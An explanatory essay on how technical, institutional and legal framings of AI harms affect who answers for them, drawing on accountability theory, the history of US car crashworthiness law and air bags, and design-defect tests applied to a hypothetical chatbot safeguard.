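# When does framing AI harms as engineering problems shift responsibility away from firms?

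## What do technical, institutional and legal framings of a harm say?

A framing of a harm is a description that selects a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or wrongly denies them a loan, people can usually frame the harm in several ways. An engineer may trace it to a fault in the system, a former employee to a manager's push to release the product by spring, and a lawyer to the company's breach of a legal duty. Even if all three agree on the facts, they will disagree about who should remedy the harm and how. Scholars have debated since the 1990s whether technical framings like the engineer's make it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility.

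The idea of a frame comes from sociology, where it means a shared way for a group of people to make sense of something new. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the frames that people apply to AI, using about 370,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The professionals used frames to cope with four difficulties, including how to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society.

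Groups also compete over frames, in what sociologists call framing contests. Anthis and colleagues retell the case of the recycling industry, which spent decades fighting the phrase "resource recovery" because it lumped recycling together with burning rubbish. The industry grew quickly after its supporters got people to say "resource recovery and recycling" instead. The study of AI frames is descriptive and doesn't address the harder question of whether a frame changes who ends up paying for a harm.

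### One harm, described three ways

In an invented case, a vendor sells a résumé screener, a program that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. The vendor trained it on records of people its customers had hired, most of them under forty. An employer buys the screener, and over a year it rejects hundreds of applicants in their fifties and sixties whose experience matches that of younger applicants it lets through. No recruiter opens the rejected applicants' files.

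In a technical framing, the cause of a harm is a fault in a system and the remedy is a change to that system, as when someone says that the training data was skewed. In an institutional framing, the cause is an organisation's incentives, decisions or power, as when someone says that the vendor chose to sell the screener without testing it. In a legal framing, the harm is a breach of a duty that a court or regulator can enforce, as when someone calls the rejections unlawful age discrimination.

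| | Technical | Institutional | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too few older people in the hiring records | A decision to sell without testing, and the sales target behind it | A breach of the duty not to disadvantage applicants because of their age |
| Who must act | The vendor's engineers | The vendor's executives and board | Whoever owed the duty: the employer, and in some places the vendor too |
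| Remedy | Rebalance the data, retrain, test again | Change who can approve a release and what they must see first | Compensation, an order to stop, perhaps a fine |
| Evidence needed | The training data, and scores broken down by age | Emails, minutes, release schedules, testing budgets | Facts that meet the legal definition of discrimination, and an answer to any defence |

The remedies differ in whom they help. Retraining the screener or adding a rule about testing before release can help future applicants, but does nothing for people already rejected. Compensation reaches those people, though a settlement can pay them without anyone finding out what caused their scores.

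Outsiders can also get technical evidence more easily than institutional evidence. They can submit pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year and compare the scores. The emails that would show why nobody at the vendor ran such a test are on the vendor's servers, and usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. That alone may tilt public discussion towards technical explanations, regardless of what the companies want.

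The distinction between technical and institutional framings depends on what counts as part of the AI system. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose proposal Anthis and colleagues discuss, would include the people around the software. On that definition, the vendor's failure to test is itself a fault in the system, and the two framings largely overlap. They remain distinct if the system is defined more narrowly as the software with its data and hardware.

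### Known defects and unsolved problems

A technical framing attributes a harm either to a known defect, which is a fault that an available, safer design would have prevented, or to an unsolved problem, which is a fault that nobody yet knows how to prevent. It matters a good deal which of the two a company offers.

The screener described so far has a known defect. The vendor could have found it in an afternoon by comparing average scores by age and, we assume, fixed it by rebalancing the records. Now suppose the vendor does balance the records, removes every date and tests the result, but the screener still marks older people down. It picks up faint cues, such as the names of office programs that fell out of use in 1998, and no available method removes these cues without making the scores useless. The applicants suffer the same harm as before, but the vendor now has an unsolved problem.

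The line between unavoidable and negligent errors moves over time. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that better debugging tools and changing professional norms can turn an "inevitable" error into a sloppy or negligent one, for which programmers then have to answer. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, has moved the line the other way. A system that learns statistically will make some mistakes however well its makers build it, so more kinds of error can plausibly pass as unavoidable.

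Someone has to classify each fault, and the company that made the system usually knows most about the alternatives it had, but it also has an obvious interest in how the fault is classified.

When a flaw has no technical fix, the vendor still has to decide whether to sell the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports the view of several writers that the people who oversee a computer system must accept responsibility for the decision to use one. A vendor that cannot stop its hiring screener from detecting age can still keep it off the market, or sell it only to employers who promise to read every application. The question of why it did neither belongs to the institutional framing rather than the technical one.

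### Causing a problem and being obliged to solve it

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield, in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), distinguished causal responsibility, which concerns what brought a problem about, from political responsibility, which concerns who is obliged to address it. For example, a city has to clear snow from its streets even though it did not cause the snow.

*Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appreciation of Gusfield's book on drink-driving, summarises the book's argument that research and policy built the problem around the "killer drunk". They therefore placed the source of crashes in the motorist's moral failings, when they could have looked to social institutions or the physical environment. Gusfield attributed this focus to political and ethical choices, because the facts about crashes did not require it. *How Citizens Think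 about National Issues* similarly distinguishes responsibility for an issue's origin from responsibility for its "treatment", and advances the theory that people's opinions on an issue depend above all on whom they hold responsible for it.

The résumé vendor can accept responsibility for causing the harm or for fixing it without accepting both. It can agree to fix the screener while denying that it caused anything, since it merely inherited other people's hiring records. Or it can admit that its model is at fault but call on the research community to find a solution. To know what the vendor has conceded, one has to ask separately whether it admits causing the harm and whether it accepts a duty to fix it.

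A harm can have more than one cause. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Both the skewed records and the decision to skip testing meet this definition, because in the example the older applicants would have got their interviews if either had been absent. Being a cause is one of four senses of responsibility that the paper distinguishes, along with having duties attached to a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A screener can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot be liable because, unlike a company, an AI system is not a legal person in any legal system.

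So the technical and institutional accounts of the screener can both be true without weakening each other. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, each with a bullet that would have killed her. Each is fully responsible despite the other's shot. Yet the same article cites evidence that once people have identified one responsible party, they tend to assign less responsibility to the others. If that is right, a technical explanation could reduce the blame people place on a company just because they heard it first, even if it contradicts nothing the company's critics say.

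### What it means to be accountable

People use "accountability" loosely, often as a synonym for openness or good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a definition that researchers could use to check whether an organisation is accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or the press. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

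Some scholars disputed the last element because they thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it there is only "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can be formal, such as fines and damages, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself, since an ombudsman who can only expose waste may still prompt a parliament to act. Publishing documents is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place.

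By this standard, a vendor that openly describes its skewed data on its website has been transparent. It becomes accountable when, for example, an employment regulator can demand the test results, judge them inadequate and order the vendor to withdraw the product. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so applying the model to private firms extends it, as Cooper and colleagues also do. Their version requires specifying, in each case, who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

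Liability is a narrower concept. It is a legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm, and it doesn't require an explanation, so an insurer can settle a claim without giving one. Conversely, a chief executive may have to explain a disaster to a parliamentary committee and resign over it without owing the victims any money.

The commonest route to liability runs through negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken, and causing harm by that failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, which has three conditions:

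- the act caused the harm;
- the act was faulty, because it made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence;
- the harm that followed was of the same sort as the harm that the act made likely.

Foreseeability belongs with the second and third conditions. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable firm would have expected that kind of harm. A careful firm looking at the résumé vendor's records, which were mostly of young people, would have expected problems for older applicants. The vendor did not also have to foresee that a particular 58-year-old bookkeeper would lose a particular job. If the screener had instead damaged the recruiters' eyesight, the vendor's carelessness about age would have been irrelevant.

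A problem can be unsolved and still be foreseeable. The vendor in the second version of the story doesn't know how to remove the cues to age, but it knows from its tests that they are there. The lack of a solution may defeat the complaint that the vendor should have built a better screener, but it is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the vendor should have warned its customers. Strict liability, which applies to some products and activities, does not require fault, so the responsible party pays even if it took every care.

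### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as computers took over work that people used to answer for, and she identified four barriers to it. Her argument drew partly on the Therac-25, a radiation-treatment machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to *therac 25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. Nissenbaum also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which examines how machine learning has affected the four barriers.

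**Many hands.** No one person makes every decision in a company. Several teams write separate parts of a product, those parts depend on other people's software, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more steps. One group chooses the data and defines the task, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and others monitor it in use. Many builders also start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through all this as a solvable technical challenge.

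Bovens notes that courts and administrative bodies often treat an organisation itself as the actor and hold it to account for the collective result, without working out which employee did what. This would avoid having to divide responsibility among the vendor's many teams, but not among the vendor, the employer that set the cut-off score and the supplier of the underlying model.

Programmers spoke of software bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", which implies that no one is to blame for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gotterbarn's argument that saying "bug" or "computer error" instead of "programmer error" discourages people from seeing the mistakes as their own. Cooper and colleagues suggest that blaming bugs may have been an evident ploy in 1996. Machine learning has made the excuse more respectable, since many experts would call a certain rate of misclassification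 a feature of the method. They imagine a skin-cancer detector that its makers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it performs as promised, the makers can say that they expected each missed tumour. If it performs much worse, they can call the drop a bug, when the real cause may be that they tested it carelessly or on patients unlike those it is now used on.

**The computer as scapegoat.** Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since it helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Firms can now use mathematics as a similar excuse. When Northpointe, which makes a tool that scores defendants' risk for the courts, faced evidence of racial bias, it replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one by which no bias appeared. The incompatibility is real, but somebody still had to choose which definition the tool would satisfy.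 Cooper and colleagues add that a firm can switch excuses, calling an error a bug until someone objects and then pointing out that the system is within its stated error rate. The scapegoat can also be a person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Software companies have secured strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for what those products do, often in terms of service that users click through. Cooper and colleagues note that firms have cited trade secrets in refusing to open their systems to independent auditors, so ownership can also let firms withhold the evidence a legal claim would need. For harms that many parties contribute to, they prefer strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them, so that victims don't bear the losses from bad luck.

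The 2022 paper's argument is conceptual, and its cancer detector is hypothetical. It describes ways developers could avoid accountability but does not measure how often they do. It also includes a counterexample to its more pessimistic passages. Computer scientists mostly blamed discriminatory results on skewed training data, rather than dismissing them as a bug or as inherent in the mathematics. Skewed data could have served as an excuse too, but they went on to develop methods that cope with it. Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign that the barriers can weaken, because the field came to expect more of the people who build models. By Bovens's definition, this is a partial success at best, because a profession's expectations can shape what engineers do at work, but a rejected applicant has no way to invoke them.

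### How to tell whether responsibility has moved

Anyone who claims that a framing shifts responsibility needs to say what they are comparing it with. If the employer had first blamed the rejections on older applicants' lack of computer skills, saying "the training data was skewed" would move responsibility off the applicants and towards the vendor. The same sentence would move responsibility away from the vendor's executives and on to a dataset if a newspaper had already reported that they skipped the tests to meet a sales target.

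So to tell whether a framing has shifted responsibility, we need to know which rival account it is being compared with, and who must now answer to whom and with what consequences. The vendor may say "we take full responsibility" and retrain the screener the same week, but it still answers to no one until a regulator, court or other forum can ask why the tests never took place and penalize it if the explanation is poor.

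## How did car makers become answerable for injuries in crashes?

For the first half of the twentieth century, most Americans who worked on road safety blamed crashes on drivers. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, describes a network of traffic police, driving teachers and safety associations who believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. These groups asked for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving. Albaum is a former officer of an insurance company that supported air bag rules and does not claim to be neutral, but Jain (2004), in *Dangerous Instrumentality*, gives much the same account from a legal perspective.

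Jain begins in Atlanta in 1905, when an unlicensed nineteen-year-old drove a borrowed car into a group of children and killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis. Branch's mother sued the car's owner and the men who kept the garage. She argued that a machine so heavy, fast and complicated was dangerous in itself, like dynamite, and that they should therefore be liable for the harm it caused. She lost, and in Jain's reading, decisions like this one established in law that the car was an ordinary object that caused harm only when someone drove it negligently.

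After *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a defective wheel collapsed under the driver, courts held car makers liable for accidents caused by careless construction. If the car worked and the driver made a mistake, however, the driver was also held responsible for the injuries. A few people objected. A conference appointed by President Roosevelt in 1936 concluded that engineering would protect drivers from their own folly better than policing could. In 1941 the writer Arthur Stevens said it would be easier to teach a few car executives to change their designs than to teach everyone else to drive safely. Albaum reports that hardly anyone took notice.

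### The second collision

Doctors and engineers who saw crash injuries were among the first to look at the inside of the car. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon, designed a padded dashboard after treating many patients whose faces had been smashed on unpadded ones. By the 1950s researchers at Cornell, the University of California and elsewhere were crashing cars on purpose and measuring what happened to the occupants.

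Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who later became the car industry's best-known critic, turned their findings into an argument about responsibility in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (1958). He divided a crash into two collisions. First the car hits something, and then the occupant hits the steering wheel, the dashboard or the mirror, or flies out through a door that has burst open. The injuries come from this "second collision". Even when a driver's mistake sends the car into a tree, the shape of the dashboard helps to explain the driver's crushed chest.

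Nader proposed asking which avoidable causes contribute to deaths and injuries, rather than what causes accidents. He granted that education and enforcement had prevented some accidents. But drivers will always make some mistakes, and a policy aimed only at preventing mistakes does nothing for people in the crashes that still happen.

Nader also had evidence that many of these causes were avoidable. Cornell's aeronautical laboratory had built a demonstration car with over sixty safety features, in which an occupant could survive a head-on collision at 50 mph with minor scratches. The car cost a tiny fraction of Buick's annual advertising spending. The dangers were therefore known defects, and car makers had not put the safer designs into production. He cited estimates that better design and restraints would save 20,000 to 30,000 lives a year, at least half of the roughly 40,000 then being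 lost.

The article also framed unsafe cars as an institutional problem. Nader wrote that car companies employed skilled safety engineers but stylists overruled them, and that no company wanted to spend money on safety while a rival won customers with a new tail fin. He expected little from the courts. He had found no reported case in which an injured person sued over a car's interior after someone else caused the crash, and he thought few experts would testify against the industry. He wanted Congress to give the problem to a specialised agency.

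### Two courts, one question

The question reached the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966). Roy Evans was crossing an intersection in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit the left side, which collapsed and killed him. General Motors had built the car on an X-shaped frame without side rails, although some of its other cars and some of its competitors' cars had them.

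Two of the three judges ruled for General Motors. They accepted that the company could foresee collisions, but held that a car's "intended purpose" did not include taking part in them. They said that General Motors also knew people sometimes drove into lakes, yet nobody suggested that it had to fit cars with pontoons. They thought the legislature should decide whether cars had to be safe in collisions. Judge Kiley dissented, arguing that the company owed users reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents, even though nobody could prevent them all.

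Two years later another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). In February 1964 Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan in a borrowed 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The car's steering shaft was a solid rod that ran from 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver, so in a crash at the left front it would take the force first and carry it towards the driver's head. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. He said that shafts moved back much less in cars designed to limit that movement. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safer in a collision.

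The company conceded that a car must be reasonably fit for its intended use, so the judges had to decide what that use was. They reasoned that people use cars on crowded roads, where collisions are "statistically inevitable". They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. They said a maker that knows this cannot claim that it never intended its cars to crash. They also quoted one of the company's own safety engineers, who had written in 1962 that two-car collisions were so common that car structures had to be evaluated for them.

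The court derived a duty of reasonable care in design from foreseeability. Makers had to do what was reasonable under the "state of the art", so the duty covered known defects but not unsolved problems, and it did not require an accident-proof car. Makers were also liable only for injuries beyond those the crash would have caused anyway. If a driver would have broken an arm in any car but lost an eye because of this one, the maker owes damages only for the eye. General Motors objected that juries could not separate the two, and the court answered that they already made comparable divisions in other kinds of case. The court added a duty to warn of hidden dangers, though it acknowledged that few Corvairs would sell with such a warning.

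To decide whether Larsen could sue, the judges assumed that the Corvair was defective. They sent the case back to the trial court without finding that it was.

Both courts accepted that crashes were foreseeable, so foreseeability alone can't explain why they disagreed. A law review note, *"Intended Use" and the Unsafe Automobile* (1968), suggests that policy was a large part of the reason. Judges thought that passengers should accept the risks of driving, and they worried about burdening a large industry. Yet courts were already requiring makers of farm machinery to guard against obvious dangers. According to the note, no one before Larsen had won on appeal by arguing that a car's design had made crash injuries worse. The Seventh Circuit overruled its *Evans* decision eleven years after making it.

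### The 1966 law and the death rate

Between the two rulings, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the first law to make car safety a federal concern. It wrote Nader's distinction into law by letting the government set standards against both the unreasonable risk that a car's design would lead to a crash and the unreasonable risk of death or injury when a crash occurred. According to a summary of a history of car safety from NCJRS (1989), a US government reference service, car makers had little presence in Washington, and crash-injury research gave the activists a technical foundation.

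In Larsen's case, General Motors argued that only this law should set safety requirements. The judges pointed to a clause in it under which a maker can be liable in an ordinary lawsuit even if it complies with a federal standard. Makers would therefore answer to both a regulator and juries.

It is hard to tell how many lives the law saved. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had fallen from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, without any federal design standards. They rose to 5.5 over the next four years, stayed above 5.2 until 1971, and then fell steadily to 2.7 in 1983. From 1965 to 1983 the rate fell by an average of just under 4% a year, about the same as between 1947 and 1961, although it fell faster after 1971. Standards for new cars work slowly because people keep their old ones for years, so the figures are consistent with the law having worked, but also with a long decline that would have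 continued without it.

Estimates for particular devices are firmer. *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 account by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets car safety standards, estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. But only 14% of drivers wore one in 1983. The belt was an engineering remedy that worked only if people wore it, so it is difficult to divide the credit between design and behaviour.

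### The case against the new duty

Hoenig and Werber (1971), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, called the new doctrine "untenable". They described a case they considered typical, in which a snub-nosed, eleven-year-old van runs into the back of a truck at about 50 mph, killing the van's two occupants. Nothing in the van has failed, but the plaintiffs claim it was defective because there was so little metal in front of the passengers. Hoenig and Werber argued that if this were enough for liability, makers would become the insurers of everyone who crashes. They listed many decisions, some unpublished, in which courts had refused to extend liability that far. In one, a Wisconsin judge observed that anyone who buys a small Volkswagen knows how it will fare against a heavier vehicle.

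The court in Larsen's case required reasonable care and made the maker pay only for additional injury. The complaint about insurers leaves out these limits. The Volkswagen example is a better objection. Almost any car would be safer if it were heavier and more expensive, so someone has to decide how much protection a cheap car must offer. Courts later developed tests for weighing such trade-offs.

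A second complaint was that juries are bad at setting engineering rules. Babcock (1994), who worked at General Motors, made this complaint in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*. He imagined three people who sue over the position of the same fuel tank. One says it should have been on the left, another on the right, and another on either side, and all three win. Three more people make the same claims and lose, and no jury gives its reasons. An engineer can't learn from these verdicts where to put the tank, whereas a regulation sets the rule in advance and protects every buyer. Nader had also preferred an agency to the courts, but car makers had no federal standards to meet at the time.

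Other critics thought the country had focused too much on cars and neglected drivers. The safety researcher Leonard Evans made this case in a letter to American Scientist. From 1979 to 2002, Britain, Canada and Australia cut road deaths by an average of 49%, while the United States cut them by 16%. If the United States had kept pace, about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died. Evans blamed an American belief that the way to reduce deaths was to make cars safer to crash in.

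His figures are good evidence that the United States missed something, but weaker evidence that crashworthy design was a mistake, because a country can improve its cars and still do badly on speeding, drunk driving and seat belt use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to its own crash tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The IIHS is assessing its own programme and its estimate may be too high, but the true number is very unlikely to be close to zero.

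### Air bags and the return of the motorist

Since few people wore seat belts, safety advocates wanted a device that would work without anyone's cooperation. The government first required these "passive restraints", such as air bags, in a 1970 rule. Car makers resisted, and officials delayed, suspended, reissued and rescinded the rule before reinstating it in 1984. Opponents wanted laws requiring people to wear seat belts, which would have left motorists responsible for protecting themselves. Jameson Wetmore, a historian of car safety, treats the 1970s proposals as experiments in dividing responsibility among occupants, makers and government (article abstract on Legal History Blog, 2015).

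An air bag has to inflate in about 25 milliseconds, before the occupant reaches the dashboard. Inflating that fast takes a force that can kill someone already close to the bag, such as a short driver, a child thrown forward by braking, or a baby in a rear-facing seat. *Monitoring Air Bag Performance* (Wetmore, 2005) describes how engineers gradually learned this. In a 1991 test, an air bag hit an infant seat and blew it into the back of the car. By November 1996, NHTSA had attributed the deaths of twenty adults and thirty children to air bags.

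At about the same time, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people, 1,500 of them drivers. But the benefits and the deaths fell on different people. By the spring of 1997, researchers had found that air bags killed 3.5 children for each child they saved, and there were calls to remove them from cars. The long-run totals are far more favourable. *Airbags*, a page by Mueller for the IIHS, cites federal estimates that frontal air bags had saved 70,059 lives up to 2019 and caused just over 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008. Children and infants made up more than 60% of those deaths.

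Redesign would take years and would not help people whose cars already had the old air bags. So in 1996 NHTSA, the car makers, their suppliers and the insurers began a campaign to change motorists' behavior. They told people to belt everyone in, put children aged twelve and under in the back, and sit at least ten inches from the air bag. Americans now had new duties because of a device that was meant to protect them however they behaved. The campaign's former director reported that the share of parents who thought it safe for children aged eight or under to ride in front of an air bag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002.

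The car makers had asked for a mandatory warning label in 1992, with stronger wording than the agency adopted. None wanted to be the only one warning its customers, because it feared losing sales to competitors that didn't. Their request was good safety practice, but a warning also makes the motorist partly responsible for any later death.

The design of the air bags was also at fault. NHTSA based its safety star ratings on high-speed tests with dummies the size of adult men, and engineers found that these tests favoured fast, powerful bags. The agency relaxed some of its rules, and makers reduced the bags' power. Wetmore doubts that this mattered as much as the campaign did, because deaths from air bags fell from 43 in 1997 to 11 in 2000, when few cars on the road had the new bags. This argument is persuasive for those three years, but the redesign mattered a great deal over a longer period.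 In a later analysis of crashes up to 2004, NHTSA found that children in the front seat had a 45% lower risk of dying in a frontal crash with the redesigned bags than with the originals.

The argument about liability continued after motorists took on their new duties. Norton (1998) pointed out in *What Happens when Air Bags Kill* that the federal standard did not specify how fast an air bag should inflate, so makers had chosen the force themselves. He used the reasoning from Larsen's case to argue that makers should, in some circumstances, pay for injuries they had known would happen.

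### Does whoever defines the risk decide who is responsible?

Wetmore draws a general thesis from this history in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004). He argues that those who controlled the precise definition of risk had the advantage in deciding both the remedy and who had to carry it out. Four definitions competed at one time or another:

| What the risk is | Remedy | Who has to act |
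|---|---|---|
| Careless driving | Education and enforcement | Drivers and police |
| A car that injures people when it crashes | Safer interiors, frames and restraints | Makers |
| People sitting too close to an air bag | Belts, back seats, ten inches of distance | Motorists and parents |
| An air bag too powerful for small people | Weaker bags and different tests | Makers and NHTSA |

The remedies do follow from the definitions, much as defining the problem as the "killer drunk" in Gusfield's study suggested policing drunk drivers, but a definition may have no effect. Stevens blamed car design in 1941 and changed nothing. Roy Evans's family lost their case even though the court agreed that the second collision was foreseeable. If "control" means only that a definition prevailed, the thesis is nearly a tautology, and the question is what allowed that definition to prevail. By the late 1960s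 the advocates of safer cars had test results, working alternatives and a law, none of which Stevens had. In the 1990s no single definition won, and both motorists and makers had to change.

### Why the engineering account worked against the makers

Discussing steering shafts and door latches shifted responsibility toward car makers mainly because people had been blaming drivers. If the public had already accepted Nader's other charge, that executives let stylists overrule safety engineers, discussing only the steering shaft might have shifted blame away from those executives.

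The second collision also mattered because it separated the maker's fault from the driver's. About 85 people sued General Motors over the Corvair's handling, most of them claiming that the rear axle made the car unstable. According to Time's *Torts*, the company won the first of these cases to reach a jury by persuading the California jurors that an inexperienced driver had caused the crash. Blaming the driver can be a complete defence in a dispute about what caused a crash. It was much less useful against Larsen, who could still have had a claim for what the steering shaft added to his injuries even if he had been driving badly.

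As with the résumé screener, an outsider could also get the technical evidence. Larsen could compare the Corvair with other cars without finding out who at General Motors had approved a solid shaft. Once the court had recognised the duty, a jury could order the company to pay.

People outside the car gained much less. In the 1950s and 1960s courts rejected claims from children who had run or cycled into sharp fins and ornaments on parked cars, reasoning that such collisions were not part of a car's normal use. There were exceptions, such as a 1972 case, described in Streetsblog SF's *Bringing Auto Safety Standards Into the 21st Century* (2013), in which a court held that General Motors owed a duty to a motorcycle passenger injured by the spinning blades on a hubcap. But in 2004 Jain found that bystanders still could not hold makers responsible for defective designs, even though cars had killed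 6,700 pedestrians and cyclists in the United States in 2000.

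## When does an engineering fault become a firm's legal liability?

Erling Larsen won the right to sue General Motors partly by comparing his Corvair with cars whose steering moved back less in a crash. American courts have since made such comparisons part of their tests for when a manufacturer must pay for an injury its design caused. People who say chatbots harmed them now sue under the same tests. The tests are awkward to apply to chatbots because chatbots are software and any harm they do comes through words.

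### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in a design-defect case must show that the thing that hurt them was a product, that its design was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit made to that design has it. If one car has a cracked wheel because the factory failed to follow the design, that is a manufacturing defect. Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot uses the same model, so most complaints about chatbots concern design.

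States make most US product law, and they disagree about what counts as defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A jury can apply this test to a collapsed chair without an engineer's help. The test works badly for complicated trade-offs, and in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. The court found that people don't have that knowledge about how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a collision.

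Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many courts that use the test also require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a specific safer version that the firm could have adopted at an acceptable cost. Claimants have a lighter burden in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they need only show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

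A product can also be defective because it lacked an adequate warning. In these cases, the claimant generally has to show that the firm knew or should have known of the risk, and that a warning would have changed what happened. Most claimants also claim negligence, which concerns the firm's conduct more than the product, although much of the evidence is the same for both claims.

### A safeguard that costs $4 million a year

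Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users. In long conversations with people in a mental health crisis, the chatbot sometimes starts to encourage their worst ideas. The company estimates that the resulting deaths and injuries amount to $36 million a year in harm, based on what courts usually award. Its engineers have tested a safeguard in which a second model watches for signs of crisis, stops the conversation and connects the user to a helpline. The safeguard would cost $4 million a year and cut the annual harm to $6 million, but the company decides not to use it.

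Judge Learned Hand gave the classic version of the comparison in 1947. A party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the company saved $4 million and left $30 million of preventable harm in place, so a claimant would have a very strong case.

The company will reply that engineering is only part of the cost, because the safeguard would also cut off novelists writing about suicide and nurses asking about overdoses. If those users value what they would lose at $9 million a year, the full cost is $13 million, still less than half the benefit. Leaving the safeguard out would make sense only if their loss exceeded $26 million a year. Both sides would hire experts to argue about the size of that loss.

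The claimant wants the company to add a safeguard, not to withdraw the chatbot, so the relevant costs and benefits are those of the safeguard. The company might also point out that its chatbot gives people $900 million of benefits a year, 25 times the harm, but that does not answer the claim.

The claimant must also prove causation, by showing that the safeguard would probably have prevented their own injury. If it prevents five-sixths of such injuries and nothing sets the claimant apart, the chance is about 83%, which is enough. A weaker safeguard might also cost $4 million but prevent only a third of the harm, or $12 million. Leaving it out would still be a bad decision, but the odds are two to one that any given claimant would have been injured anyway, so every claimant could lose. Chatbot users have an advantage over crash victims here, because conversation logs may show whether the safeguard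 would have been triggered.

### Taking the safeguard away

Now suppose nobody knows how to build the safeguard. Every detector engineers have tried either misses most crises or interrupts so many ordinary conversations that the chatbot becomes useless. The same people still suffer $36 million of harm, but the company now has an unsolved problem instead of a known defect.

| Claim | If the safeguard exists | If nobody can build it |
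|---|---|---|
| Defective design, with a reasonable alternative required | Strong: $4 million would have prevented $30 million of harm | Usually fails, because there is no safer design to compare |
| Defective design, judged by consumer expectations | Possible, where the court allows this test | Still possible, since users' expectations don't depend on what engineers can do |
| Failure to warn | Survives if the company knew of the risk | Survives on the same condition |
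| Negligence | The company chose not to install the safeguard | Survives only for other choices, such as skipping tests or advertising to teenagers |
| False claims of safety | Survives if the company called the chatbot safe | Survives, and may be stronger |

Even in California, where the company carries the burden of proof, it could now weigh $900 million of benefits against $36 million of harm and probably win on risk and utility. Some courts make an exception for designs so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them, and a standard example is the exploding novelty cigar. That exception would not cover a widely useful chatbot.

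This gives companies an incentive not to research alternative designs. A claimant's expert can propose a design that isn't yet on sale, but the company has the model, data and engineers needed to show that it works. If the company never pays for that research, the claimant is less likely to have a proven alternative to present in court.

Claimants can get around an unsolved engineering problem by choosing how to describe the fault. For example, there may not yet be a way to stop a model from sometimes encouraging harmful behavior in people in crisis. But a claimant can attribute the same harm to an app that let a fourteen-year-old talk to it all night without checking his age, which ordinary software can fix. A good lawyer will therefore sue over known defects in the product around the model.

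### Why courts treated software as a service

These tests matter for strict liability only if the software counts as a product. A firm that provides a service is usually liable only for carelessness. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, illustrates "product" with tangible things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Early business programs were not much like these, because programmers often wrote them for a single customer, as an architect draws up plans. Later users got software by licence or through a website, without owning an object. Developers still rely on this difference. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts how the makers of the Character.AI chatbot app argued that it was software and not a tangible good.

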